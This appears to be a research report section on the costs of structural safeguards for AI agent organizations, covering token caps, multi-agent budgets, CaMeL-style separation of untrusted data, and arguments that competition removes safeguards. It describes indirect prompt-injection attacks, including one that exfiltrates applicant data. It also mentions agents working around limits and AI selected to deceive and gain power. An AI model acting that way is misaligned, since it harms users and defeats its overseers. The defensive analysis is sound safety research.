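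A tight token budget greatly reduces the length of task that the best models can complete. AISI estimates that current frontier models can complete cybersecurity tasks that take a human about 2 hours with 80 percent reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, this rises to about 14 hours. Older models gain less from the larger budget, so for models released over the past year, the upward trend in task length is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A firm that keeps the same tight cap will therefore fall further behind rivals without one as models improve, at least in this kind of work.

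### Agents that know their budget

An agent can lose less under a cap if it knows how much it has left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited how often web research agents could search and open pages. They also built a tracker that tells the agent after every tool result how many calls it has used and how many remain. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp were:

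| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 calls | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Without tracker | 30 calls | 10.5% | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 calls | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With tracker | 10 calls | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Without the tracker, cutting the limit from 100 calls to 10 reduces the cost per correct answer by 36 percent but loses nearly a fifth of the correct answers. With the tracker, the 10-call limit reduces the cost by 32 percent and loses no correct answers. Even when it could search 100 times, the agent without the tracker averaged only about 14 searches, because it stopped once it thought it had an answer or was stuck.

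However, the tracker also helps agents with a generous limit, raising accuracy to 14.6 percent with 100 calls. BATS, a more elaborate system that adjusts its planning and checking to the remaining budget, reached 24.6 percent with the same limit. It scored only 18.7 percent when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, so much of its advantage came from using the leftover calls for new attempts. Better budgeting lets an agent do more under a tight cap, but it also increases what the agent could do without one.

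### Caps that save money

Firms have good reasons to adopt some caps even if they don't care about safety. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes limits on steps, tokens, time and spending as normal in evaluations, where they keep tests affordable. Developers of commercial agents can use the same limits to stop an agent that is repeating itself, and companies that sell model access limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. Capping the number of agents often saves money too, because coordination overhead grows faster than the team. There is little published evidence on how tight these caps are.

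AISI and the security company Irregular found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Almost no attempt succeeds on a very small budget. When the budget is very large, much of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. A firm may earn more with a cap above the level that minimizes the cost per success.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, which would be 5.4 in this example. Suppose that a million tokens cost $1, every attempt uses its whole budget, and a completed task is worth $500. These assumptions are invented.

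| Cap (tokens) | Success rate | Cost per success | Earnings per task after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | $40 | $23 |
| 4 million | 10.4% | $39 | $48 |
| 20 million | 22.9% | $87 | $94 |
| 40 million | 28.3% | $142 | $101 |
| 50 million | 30.0% | $167 | $100 |

A firm would set its cap at about 40 million tokens even without pressure from regulators. A safety cap of 20 million would lower its earnings by 7 percent, and a cap of 4 million by more than half. Yet the safeguard premium of the 4-million cap is −73 percent, because the premium doesn't count the tasks the firm no longer completes. In this example, the most profitable cap also rises in proportion to the value of a task, so a fixed safety cap lowers earnings most when tasks are most valuable.

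A safety cap often has to be tighter than a commercial one. Commercial caps stop unproductive work, so an agent that pursues a harmful aim efficiently would not trigger them. A spending limit may also be far too loose. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's cybersecurity attempts cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60.

A safety cap also restricts agents less as models improve, unless the operator tightens it. AISI gave seven models 10 million tokens each for a 32-step exercise in a simulated corporate network. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. To hold agents to the same amount of work, an operator would have to keep lowering the cap while competitors gained more and more from large budgets.

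### One agent's budget and the whole organization's

A cap on each agent's tokens does not limit an organization's total use if its agents can start more agents. For example, 1,200 agents with a million tokens each could use 1.2 billion, close to what AISI expects a week of human work to require. A cap on the whole organization limits the total, but the agents then have to share it.

*PACE* (2026) gives a formula for what remains for each agent's reasoning:

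tokens per call = (B − S) / (K × T).

B is the total budget, K is the number of agents, and T is the number of rounds in which they communicate. S is the total amount the agents use for instructions, role descriptions and message histories. If S is larger than B, no budget is left for anything else.

Suppose an organization has a budget of 100,000 tokens, and five agents communicate over four rounds. If each agent uses 10,000 tokens for instructions and histories, the team has 50,000 left for reasoning, or 2,500 for each of its 20 calls. A single agent with the same instructions would have 90,000 for its one call. Part of this per-call difference arises because the team divides its tokens among more calls. But if the operator halves the budget, the single agent still has 40,000 tokens for reasoning, while the team has none.

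Tools make the problem worse because agents have to read tool descriptions and results. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Five agents reading the same long document use five times as many input tokens as one agent would. The paper's budget therefore counts only the tokens that agents write.

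Messages add to the bill as well. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts every message twice, once for the agent that writes it and once for the agent that reads it. If each agent uses x tokens for its own work and each message has m tokens, a chain with L handoffs costs

(L + 1)x + 2mL.

If five agents each use 10,000 tokens for work and their messages are 2,000 tokens long, the group uses 66,000 tokens in total, including 16,000 for communication. Shorter messages would leave more tokens for work but carry less information.

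Experiments confirm that teams can do badly on a fixed budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agents did as well as the teams or better on questions that require combining several facts. These questions involve little tool use, but McFadyen and colleagues provide indirect evidence about tool-heavy work. They found that splitting a budget among separate attempts helped least on tasks where the agent uses tools and its changes persist. Separate attempts don't cooperate, though, so a team that shares its progress could do better.

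Careful design recovers some of the loss. *AgentBalance* (2025) chooses the models for a team first and then the links between them. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, its teams scored 71.9 percent with the tightest of four token budgets and 88.0 percent with the loosest. Two other design methods scored about 62 percent with the tightest budget. A third method came within 1.3 points of *AgentBalance* with the loosest budget, so the choice of design mattered most when tokens were scarce.

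Splitting a budget equally among agents wastes whatever the agents with easy jobs don't need. The protocol in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* instead lets all agents draw on one pool, with a ceiling on each call. When the pool runs low, the system instructs the agents to finish. For safety, an operator could also cap each agent's total use, so that no single agent takes most of the pool for a project of its own.

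### Separating untrusted data from the power to act

Permission caps are harder to design when a task needs two abilities that are dangerous together. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a colleague a summary of meeting notes that outsiders may have edited. Like the hostile web page mentioned earlier, the notes could contain hidden instructions, which security researchers call an indirect prompt injection.

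CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a design that lets an agent do both jobs while keeping them apart. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains and tests it. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary to the colleague. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools for sending anything. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it can check whether the firm's rules allow that data to go to that recipient.

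Hidden instructions may still corrupt the summary, or influence which of the planned steps the program takes, but they cannot add a step. This protection works even if no model recognizes the attack.

CaMeL makes agents less flexible because the planning model has to decide on every possible step before the agent reads any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialists handle industrial maintenance tasks. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because a CaMeL agent, unlike an ordinary one, can't add a step to its plan when a tool result shows that it needs one. In other cases, a specialist returned data for the wrong machine or period, and the program treated the data as correct.

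CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defense. If CaMeL multiplies the cost per attempt by 2.8 and lowers success by 13.4 points from an assumed 80 percent, the safeguard premium is roughly 236 percent (2.8 × 80/66.6 ≈ 3.36). Most of the premium comes from the extra tokens, and better models could reduce both the token use and the drop in success. The estimate assumes that failed tasks can be retried until they succeed, but retrying would not help with a task that no fixed plan can complete.

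The overhead differs more between input and output tokens for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that agents used 1.6 times as many input tokens and 35 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it. The agents using CaMeL had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

Giving every agent in an organization its own CaMeL does not protect the organization. In one test, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The orchestrator and the agent that read the database both followed their original plans, but the orchestrator included the database text in its message to a third agent. That agent treated the message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

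Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that a receiving agent's planner never sees untrusted text. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The guarantee so far covers hierarchical organizations, and the current software can miss some indirect effects of untrusted data on a program.

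Other successors give up some certainty for more flexibility. Progent lets a developer write precise rules about which tool calls an agent may make. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a system that keeps the usual loop, in which the agent sees each result before it chooses the next step. The paper compares all three designs on AgentDojo.

| Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
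|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | 195 of 629 |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 | 337 of 629 |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 | 356 of 629 |

SecureClaw completed about twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL and let through less than 1 percent of attacks. The size of its lead is uncertain because SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison, used adapted versions of CaMeL and a third system, and did not test an undefended agent. CaMeL's performance depends on how it is adapted. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of what each tool returns before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

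Firms probably have less commercial reason to resist simpler permission caps. A firm that gives each agent only the data it needs also protects its customers' privacy and its own secrets, and may lose little if the agent never needed the rest. CaMeL is harder to justify on those grounds, especially for a model that already resists known attacks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. On that benchmark, a firm using GPT-5.5 would see CaMeL's drawbacks but no security benefit, although attackers who adapted their methods in larger contests succeeded against every frontier model tested.

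## Whether the total cost is large, small or shrinking

A firm that separates untrusted data from the power to act will often also want resets, restricted messages and mixed models. Its total cost depends on how the extra costs of these safeguards combine.

### How premiums combine

Suppose that four safeguards have premiums of 10, 5, 8 and 15 percent. The sum is 38 percent, but premiums multiply when each safeguard also applies to the extra work that the others cause:

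1.10 × 1.05 × 1.08 × 1.15 ≈ 1.43.

The total is then about 43 percent. Overheads multiply when one safeguard creates work for another. For example, a coordinator that passes on every message also has to pass on the questions agents ask after a reset. A final review that always takes the same time adds to the total instead of multiplying it.

Safeguards cost less in total if they overlap. A firm that mixes models from several developers can't easily let its agents exchange caches, so requiring them to write in text adds little cost. If handoff notes and messages use the same fixed fields, one program can check both. Two safeguards may also make the same tasks fail. Suppose each alone lowers the success rate from 80 to 76 percent without changing the cost per attempt, which raises the cost per successful task by 5.3 percent. If both make the same tasks fail, the success rate with both in place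 stays at 76 percent and the second safeguard adds no cost. If they make different tasks fail, the rate falls to 72 percent and together they raise the cost per successful task by 11.1 percent.

If a combination of safeguards reduces performance only slightly, the agent may be working around them. Hyland and colleagues list as an open problem whether designers can restrict one component of an agent, such as how far ahead it plans, without the agent using other resources to compensate. If an agent with little memory stores its plans in project files, it loses less performance, but the memory limit also provides less protection.

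Other safeguards, such as resets and limits on communication, make each other more costly. In an invented example, an operator resets an agent every four hours. The agent needs six minutes to get oriented, and after half of all resets it lacks something important. If it can ask a colleague, it recovers the missing piece in 12 minutes, and resets add 5 percent to its working time. If it can't ask, recovery takes two hours, and resets add 27.5 percent. The limit on communication also adds 5 percent by itself. If the two safeguards didn't interact, they would add about 10 percent together, but they add about 34 percent (1.275 × 1.05 ≈ 1.34). The operator can't simply allow the questions, because the answers may bring back the plan that the reset was meant to clear.

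A token cap worsens the effect of any safeguard that uses tokens. In the earlier example of caps, an organization with 40 million tokens succeeded 28.3 percent of the time. If a safeguard multiplies the tokens needed for each task by 2.8, those 40 million tokens do only as much work as about 14 million did before, and the success rate falls to about 20 percent. The organization pays the same amount but completes about eight fewer tasks in a hundred.

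Multiplying premiums from the earlier sections gives an idea of the range:

| Safeguard | Cheaper version | More expensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Resets every eight hours | 4% (full notes) | 14% (strict notes) |
| All messages through a coordinator | 9% | 9% |
| Mixed models | 16% | 66% |
| CaMeL | Not used | 236% |
| Total | 31% | About 590% |

These totals are not estimates for a real firm, because the reset figures rest on invented values and the others come from different models and tasks. But they show that one safeguard can dominate the total. Without CaMeL, the total for the more expensive version would be 106 percent. A firm's total therefore depends far more on whether it needs a design like CaMeL than on whether its premiums add or multiply.

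The experiments described so far mostly changed one safeguard at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues came closest to measuring a combination when they added separate channels for instructions and data to agents that already used CaMeL. They did not test the separate channels without CaMeL, so their results don't show whether the two interact. Hyland and colleagues want a theory that predicts how limits on individual agents combine, which they regard as future work.

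Measuring the interactions between safeguards directly would take many runs, because four safeguards can be on or off in 16 combinations. Reliably distinguishing a success rate of 80 percent from one of 76 percent takes roughly 1,700 attempts per combination, or about 27,000 in all. At $10 per attempt, that would cost about $270,000, although using the same tasks for every combination would reduce the number of attempts needed.

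### Safeguards as good engineering

The total cost could be small if firms had their own reasons to adopt most of the safeguards. Drexler gave six such reasons, labeled C1 to C6, in his 2022 argument about collusion.

| Drexler's point | Closest safeguard | Evidence on its cost |
|---|---|---|
| C1: several diverse systems propose answers, which improves quality | Mixed models | Little or none if the models are about equally good |
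| C2: diverse critics look for bad answers | Mixed models | Depends on the critic's ability |
| C3: proposers and critics naturally have opposed objectives | None | Not measured |
| C4: sparse links avoid unwanted dependencies | Restricted communication | Often negative, but high if agents need each other's facts |
| C5: fixed models treat each problem separately, which keeps results stable | Resets | Low for separate questions, higher for long projects |
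| C6: in training, each system gets only the information relevant to its task | Limited memory | Low if the rest is irrelevant, high if it is decisive |

Drexler is right that some safeguards pay for themselves, as removing the direct links from a hybrid team did. But engineering reasons justify a safeguard only up to the point where more of it would stop improving the product. A firm adds critics until the next one would cost more than the errors it would catch, and removes links until removing another would hurt the work. Near that point, tightening a safeguard slightly costs almost nothing, but tightening it a lot can be expensive, as in the example of caps. C1 to C6 therefore give much more reason to think that mild safeguards cost little than that strict ones do.

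Commenters raised two objections about cost. One doubted that anyone could meaningfully restrict communication between models on the internet, and expected firms to deploy many models there because "that's where the economic value is". Drexler replied that one failed arrangement doesn't make collusion inevitable. That doesn't help a firm whose product is agents that negotiate with other companies' agents, because a strict limit on outside contact would eliminate the product.

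The same commenter bet that a leading language model of the time would beat a combination of smaller models with diverse training, though he knew of no test. Drexler accepted that some tasks call for large models, but his design doesn't require small ones, since one developer's large model can propose an answer and another's can criticize it. In later experiments, adding weaker models to a strong one often made the results worse, which supports a narrower version of the bet. Another participant thought people had often tried combining diverse, flawed systems and had often failed, which would explain why the idea looks neglected. Drexler answered that what works depends greatly on how capable the systems are, so past failures may be a poor guide to future costs.

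### Efficiency from specialists

Hyland and colleagues make a separate argument for low costs, which is that using a highly capable general model for a simple task is wasteful when a small specialist model or an ordinary tool could do it. An organization can also save by having a capable agent work out how to do a new task and narrow agents repeat the procedure, whose cost and failure rate the organization can measure. Hyland and colleagues expect demand for computation to grow faster than supply, and think this scarcity will push AI towards networks of smaller systems, some of them running on users' own devices.

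One of their examples is the mixture-of-experts model, a language model that uses only a small part of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token. This saves computation, but the "experts" are parts of one model with one context and one set of permissions, so an unconstrained organization gets the same saving. A firm has a reason to build the limits that protect it only when its agents specialize, with separate data and tools.

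Hyland and colleagues concede that single systems are more efficient for many tasks, partly because a single system can keep its whole history in one cache, but they maintain that teams of agents are more efficient for many important ones. They also cite research which found that a reasoning model can simulate a discussion among several agents within its own reasoning, so a firm may get some of the benefit of a team without paying for one. They recommend bounded teams where parallel work, privacy or easier checking justifies the coordination.

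This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle how large the total cost is. There is no theory yet of when several agents beat one on an equal budget, so a firm has to test its own tasks. It may find that the tasks where a team is worth having are not the ones where safeguards matter most.

### Whether development went the modular way

An older forecast allows a rough check. If modular systems are as efficient as their supporters believe, developers should have chosen them without pressure from regulators.

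In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a bounded task, with other services developing new ones. He argued that general, self-modifying agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond these "comprehensive AI services", and that services could avoid several problems "without sacrificing efficiency or generality". The report lists ways to constrain a system from outside, including limiting the information it receives, restarting it from a checkpoint to control what it retains, and assembling specialists for complex tasks. These constraints closely resemble structural safeguards, so if Drexler was right, the total cost of such safeguards should be near zero. But he compared two conceptual models and did not measure costs.

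An early critique, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), argues that a powerful service is hard to make safe and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The critic thought AI services might well replace people in most jobs before a single superhuman system existed, but he doubted that many complex tasks would divide cleanly. Writing the critique, for example, required him to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went along, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He also argued that if many services needed similar abilities, it would be cheaper to merge them.

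His objection about interfaces bears most directly on safeguards. He accepted modules, but he expected those whose roles and messages humans had specified, or could at least understand, to lose to ones the system had learned for itself. Agents that exchange internal states instead of text are faster, which gives this prediction some support, though only on small models and short questions.

Drexler had already faced a version of this question in a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, when someone asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more competitive. He doubted that training one system on everything in the world with some objective was "a coherent idea", because he could not see what single reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. With large language models, a single objective soon covered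 much of that list, because learning to predict the next token in a huge collection of text teaches a model both chemistry and Greek.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reassessment written more than four years after Drexler's report, says the main thing he missed is that training costs favor a few large models, from which most other systems descend. It assumes for illustration that automating one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion with separate systems and about $1.1 trillion with the general model.

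Running costs work in the opposite direction. A general model costs more to run than a specialized one, so a firm has a reason to adapt it to a task and then compress it as far as performance allows. According to the reassessment, this is likely for translation but not for running a company, where very general ability is valuable. The reassessment also cautions that flaws in a base model can carry over to everything built on it. A firm could reduce that risk by mixing models from different developers, but only a few developers are near the frontier, so its options are limited.

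Drexler conceded part of the point in 2023. He wrote that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that they weakened, though not decisively, his argument that such agents would be more complex than services. He also thought language models gave his view some support, because one general model can fill many focused roles. A critic in the debate over the reassessment disagreed, arguing that a few laboratories selling copies of a few large models looked more like a single agent than a market of services, since the copies had the same memories and mostly the same values.

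In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that systems with several components "have become dominant" and that coordinating them is now central. He is judging his own forecast, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also credits him in his newsletter Import AI (2026) with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services.

Both sides were partly right, since developers built large general models but then assigned them to separate roles. Where a firm already uses an AI organization for commercial reasons, limiting what each role can see or do doesn't require a new design, which keeps the premium down. This history gives no reason to expect mixing models to be free, however, and a modular system isn't necessarily bounded. Hyland and colleagues observe that networks of agents are growing up around systems that nobody designed to be bounded, and that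 bounding them would take considerable effort.

### Falling prices

Cheaper computation will not necessarily make safeguards cheaper relative to a firm's other costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million tokens fell about 60-fold, from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026. But an unconstrained rival pays the lower prices too. If all computing costs fall to a tenth, the two organizations in the first example pay $1.25 and $1.58 per success instead of $12.50 and $15.79. The difference shrinks from $3.29 to 33 cents, but the premium stays at 26 percent.

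Whether the cost in cents or the percentage matters more depends on the buyer and the market. A customer who gains $500 from a completed task will hardly care about 33 cents, and may gladly pay it for a lower risk of harm. But a firm that sells a standard service at close to its computing cost still has a 26 percent disadvantage.

Many firms also pay for staff, sales and support. If computing makes up a fifth of a firm's total costs, a 26 percent premium on computing raises the total by 5.2 percent. If lower prices reduce computing to a fiftieth of the total, the same premium adds only about half a percent. The premium would then matter little, unless the firm responded to the lower prices by buying more computation. AISI's results suggest that many firms will do so, because larger budgets let their agents complete more tasks.

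Falling token prices can raise the premium, because some parts of a safeguard don't use tokens. Suppose an attempt costs $10, and a safeguard adds $2 in tokens and 50 cents in human checking. If the success rate is unchanged, the premium is 25 percent. If token prices then fall to a tenth, the attempt costs $1, and the safeguard adds 20 cents in tokens and the same 50 cents in human checking. The premium is now 70 percent, although the safeguard costs $1.80 less than before. To lower the percentage, the firm would have to automate the checking, and would then rely on AI to enforce a limit on AI.

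The premium also changes if prices fall unevenly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds sharply different price paths for flagship, mid-range and economy models, and that the most expensive input tokens cost 15,000 times as much as the cheapest. A safeguard whose extra work runs on economy models becomes relatively cheaper if their prices fall faster than flagship prices. Lower economy prices don't reduce the cost of a safeguard that requires a second flagship model.

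### More capable models

Better models reduce the part of the premium that comes from failures, as long as the tasks stay the same. At success rates of 80 and 76 percent, the premium was 5.3 percent. If better models halve the failures in both organizations, the rates rise to 90 and 88 percent and the premium falls to 2.3 percent. If they eliminate 90 percent of the failures, the rates rise to 98 and 97.6 percent and the premium falls to 0.4 percent. A safeguard can therefore become almost free for routine work. But when those tasks become easy, firms give their agents harder ones, on which success rates are lower and losing a piece of context matters more.

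Several results suggest that better models also lose less from the limits themselves. The newer Claude models lost less through compaction, and in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the two strongest models lost less under CaMeL than the others. If the trend continues, a future agent may need only a short note after a reset and a few words from a colleague.

On the other hand, capable models can make better use of the freedom that a safeguard takes away. The strongest models gained most from large token budgets, and only one of the models in Anthropic's game experiment worked successfully on shared files. An agent that learns well on the job also loses more when the operator clears its memory. The premium for resets already rose once, when newer models stopped needing them. It could rise again, even though each new session starts faster, because a rival's agent that isn't reset would have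 months of useful experience.

Most premiums will probably fall for well-understood tasks of moderate length, but they may well stay high or rise for the longest and most valuable projects.

### From cost to delay

A premium can also be expressed as time. If costs are falling quickly, a constrained organization will soon be able to offer what its unconstrained rival offers today at the same price. Let g be the factor by which the cost of a fixed level of performance falls each year. The delay in years is

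delay = ln(1 + premium) / ln g.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of price and performance in AI, gives a range of 5 to 10 for g. The table also includes a slower and a faster rate.

| Premium | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 26% | 8.7 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 43% | 13.5 weeks | 11.7 weeks | 8.1 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
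| 236% | 45 weeks | 39 weeks | 27 weeks | 21 weeks |

The slower rate is close to the yearly fall in the median token price, which probably understates g because it doesn't hold performance constant. The faster rate comes from a single comparison in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $30 per million tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in February 2025, cost $0.10 and outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks. The price therefore fell about 300-fold in 23 months, or roughly 20-fold a year. One striking pair of models is a poor guide to the average decline, and the price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a task needs.

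The delays would be much longer if progress in AI models slowed. *The Price of Progress* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that hardware performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. If AI became cheaper only through this improvement in hardware, a premium of 26 percent would mean a delay of about 46 weeks.

The delay does not disappear as prices fall, because the rival's costs keep falling too. After seven weeks, the constrained organization matches the price its rival charged at the start, but by then the rival's price has fallen further. If the premium and the rate of progress stay constant, the gap stays at seven weeks. The formula also assumes that the constrained organization can do the task at all. If a safeguard makes a task impossible, cheaper tokens won't help, and the delay lasts until a better model or design can do the task within the safeguard's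 limits.

In many markets, a delay of five to seven and a half weeks would hardly matter. A company that chooses an accounting supplier once a year won't switch because another supplier will reach the same price a few weeks sooner. The delay matters more when being first is worth a lot, as in finding a security flaw before an attacker does or making a discovery that only one firm can patent.

A safeguard can also slow down each decision. One commenter on Drexler's ideas argued that in a conflict between AI systems, a group of services would take longer than a single agent to observe, decide and act. Cheaper tokens don't shorten this delay if the time is spent waiting for messages or for a human's approval.

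The gap can grow if the organization's work is to improve AI, because the constrained firm then also progresses more slowly. If two firms spend the same amount on AI research, and progress is proportional to the research each completes, a firm with a premium of 26 percent completes 79 percent as much as its rival (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79). It is about 11 weeks behind after one year and 21 weeks after two. The real gap would probably grow more slowly, since extra research tends to bring diminishing returns and firms learn from each other's results.

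## The argument that competition removes safeguards

A safeguard can put a firm weeks behind its rivals, or further behind if its agents do research on AI. Several writers expect competition to turn disadvantages of this kind into the end of the safeguards themselves. Their argument has four premises:

1. Structural safeguards leave a lasting cost in money, speed or quality.
2. Buyers and investors reward performance, and cannot see or do not pay for the safety gained.
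3. The advantage of going without safeguards compounds, because unconstrained firms reinvest their profits, attract investors or find imitators.
4. Nothing outside the market offsets that advantage.

If all four premises are true, unconstrained organizations displace constrained ones, or constrained ones drop their safeguards. The conclusion needs all four. If a safeguard pays for itself, nobody has a commercial reason to drop it. If buyers pay enough for safety, a constrained firm earns back what it spends on safeguards. If its disadvantage doesn't compound, the firm stays a fixed distance behind its rivals and may survive. A law that binds every firm equally removes the advantage of operating without safeguards.

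### Two ways to lose a safeguard

Unconstrained organizations displace constrained ones when customers and capital move to the unconstrained firms. This takes time, because those firms have to build capacity and win business. A firm can drop its own safeguard without any customers moving, just because its managers fear that rivals will pull ahead. An engineer may also remove a limit because it slows the product down, without thinking about rivals, as happened with resets at Anthropic.

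Market share figures would show displacement but not change inside a firm, because the firm keeps its name and customers. Buyers who prefer constrained firms can slow displacement, but they can prevent internal change only if someone keeps checking that the safeguard still works. A safeguard may remain formally in place after it has stopped working, as when a human must approve each action but has only two seconds to do so.

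### From tools to whole economies

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern compares AI systems that only give people information (tools) with systems that act for themselves (agents). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that tools could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than agents. His example was Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the decision to the driver. Gwern replies that people want to reach their destination rather than get directions, and will prefer a product that takes them there.

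His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes how much faster a process can get when only some of its steps speed up. If a human causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. Suppose an agent takes nine hours to do a job and a human takes one hour to approve the result. Removing the approval saves 10 percent of the time. Once a better model does the job in one hour, removing the approval saves 50 percent. The pressure to remove human checks therefore grows as the AI improves.

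The human may also become a source of errors. In chess contests between teams that combined people and computers, people at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because a human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes with a stray mouse click. He also gives an example from inside an organization, the US Air Force, which had trouble finding enough pilots to oversee its drones. He saw signs that operational pressure was making the pilots' control a formality.

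Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, so it can act as a tool whenever that works better. By the same reasoning, an AI organization whose agents may all write to each other should never do worse than one with restricted links, because its agents can leave the extra links unused. Yet in the experiments of Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams with a coordinator were less efficient when their agents also had direct links. Gwern's proof assumes that an agent can learn when not to act, and the agents in these experiments apparently had not learned this.

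Later events support his main prediction. A contributor to *AGI isn't just a technology*, a discussion on LessWrong, recalls that in June 2020 it took only a few weeks for someone to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, attributes the trend to customer demand for agents. However, customers who want agents do not necessarily want them without limits, and many commercial agents already run with spending caps and restricted permissions.

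Gwern writes mostly about single systems and the people who supervise them. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, writes about firms and their dealings with each other. In his story of a "production web", companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another faster and faster, until human-run banks are too slow for them and they switch to digital currencies. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need but machines don't.

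Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and the outcome is the same each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. Competitive pressure acts as the control loop that keeps the process on track, so reforming one company may achieve little. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. A person who wanders off will soon rejoin the others, so it may be easier to redirect the whole group than one member.

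The story also suggests a cost that the safeguard premium leaves out. A firm with slow approvals also delays its trading partners, who may stop dealing with it even if it charges no more than its rivals.

Critch's stories describe a possible outcome, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. One critic asked why a fully automated firm that served its shareholders couldn't trade and produce as efficiently as any other. If it could, competition wouldn't remove it. This is a good objection when the safeguard is the agents' own good aims, because acting on them may not make the firm less efficient. It is weaker for structural safeguards, because a firm that resets its agents or makes them wait for permission may be slower however good their aims are.

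In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes the argument in evolutionary terms. Selection requires that things vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some variants spread better than others. He argues that AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Corporations and militaries then choose among these systems under competitive pressure. He expects the most successful agents to be those that replace people, deceive, and gain power, even if nobody set out to build them that way.

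Among AI organizations, the trait that spreads could be a way of arranging agents. Rivals can copy an arrangement in days, while a firm that uses it may take years to grow. But selection works most predictably with many competitors and faithful copying. With only a few large developers, luck and individual managers' choices may matter more. Hendrycks doesn't think the result is inevitable, and his proposed remedies include limits on what agents can do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

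*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. These systems have served human interests partly because they could not function without human workers and citizens. As AI takes over more of the work, they depend less on people, and people lose influence over them even if no AI system seizes power. For example, a government that taxes automated companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. If this argument is right, the institutions that might offset competition are also subject to competitive pressure.

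The AI developer Anthropic also predicts that some institutions will become mixtures of humans and AI, while others will consist only of AI agents where agents are faster or cheaper.

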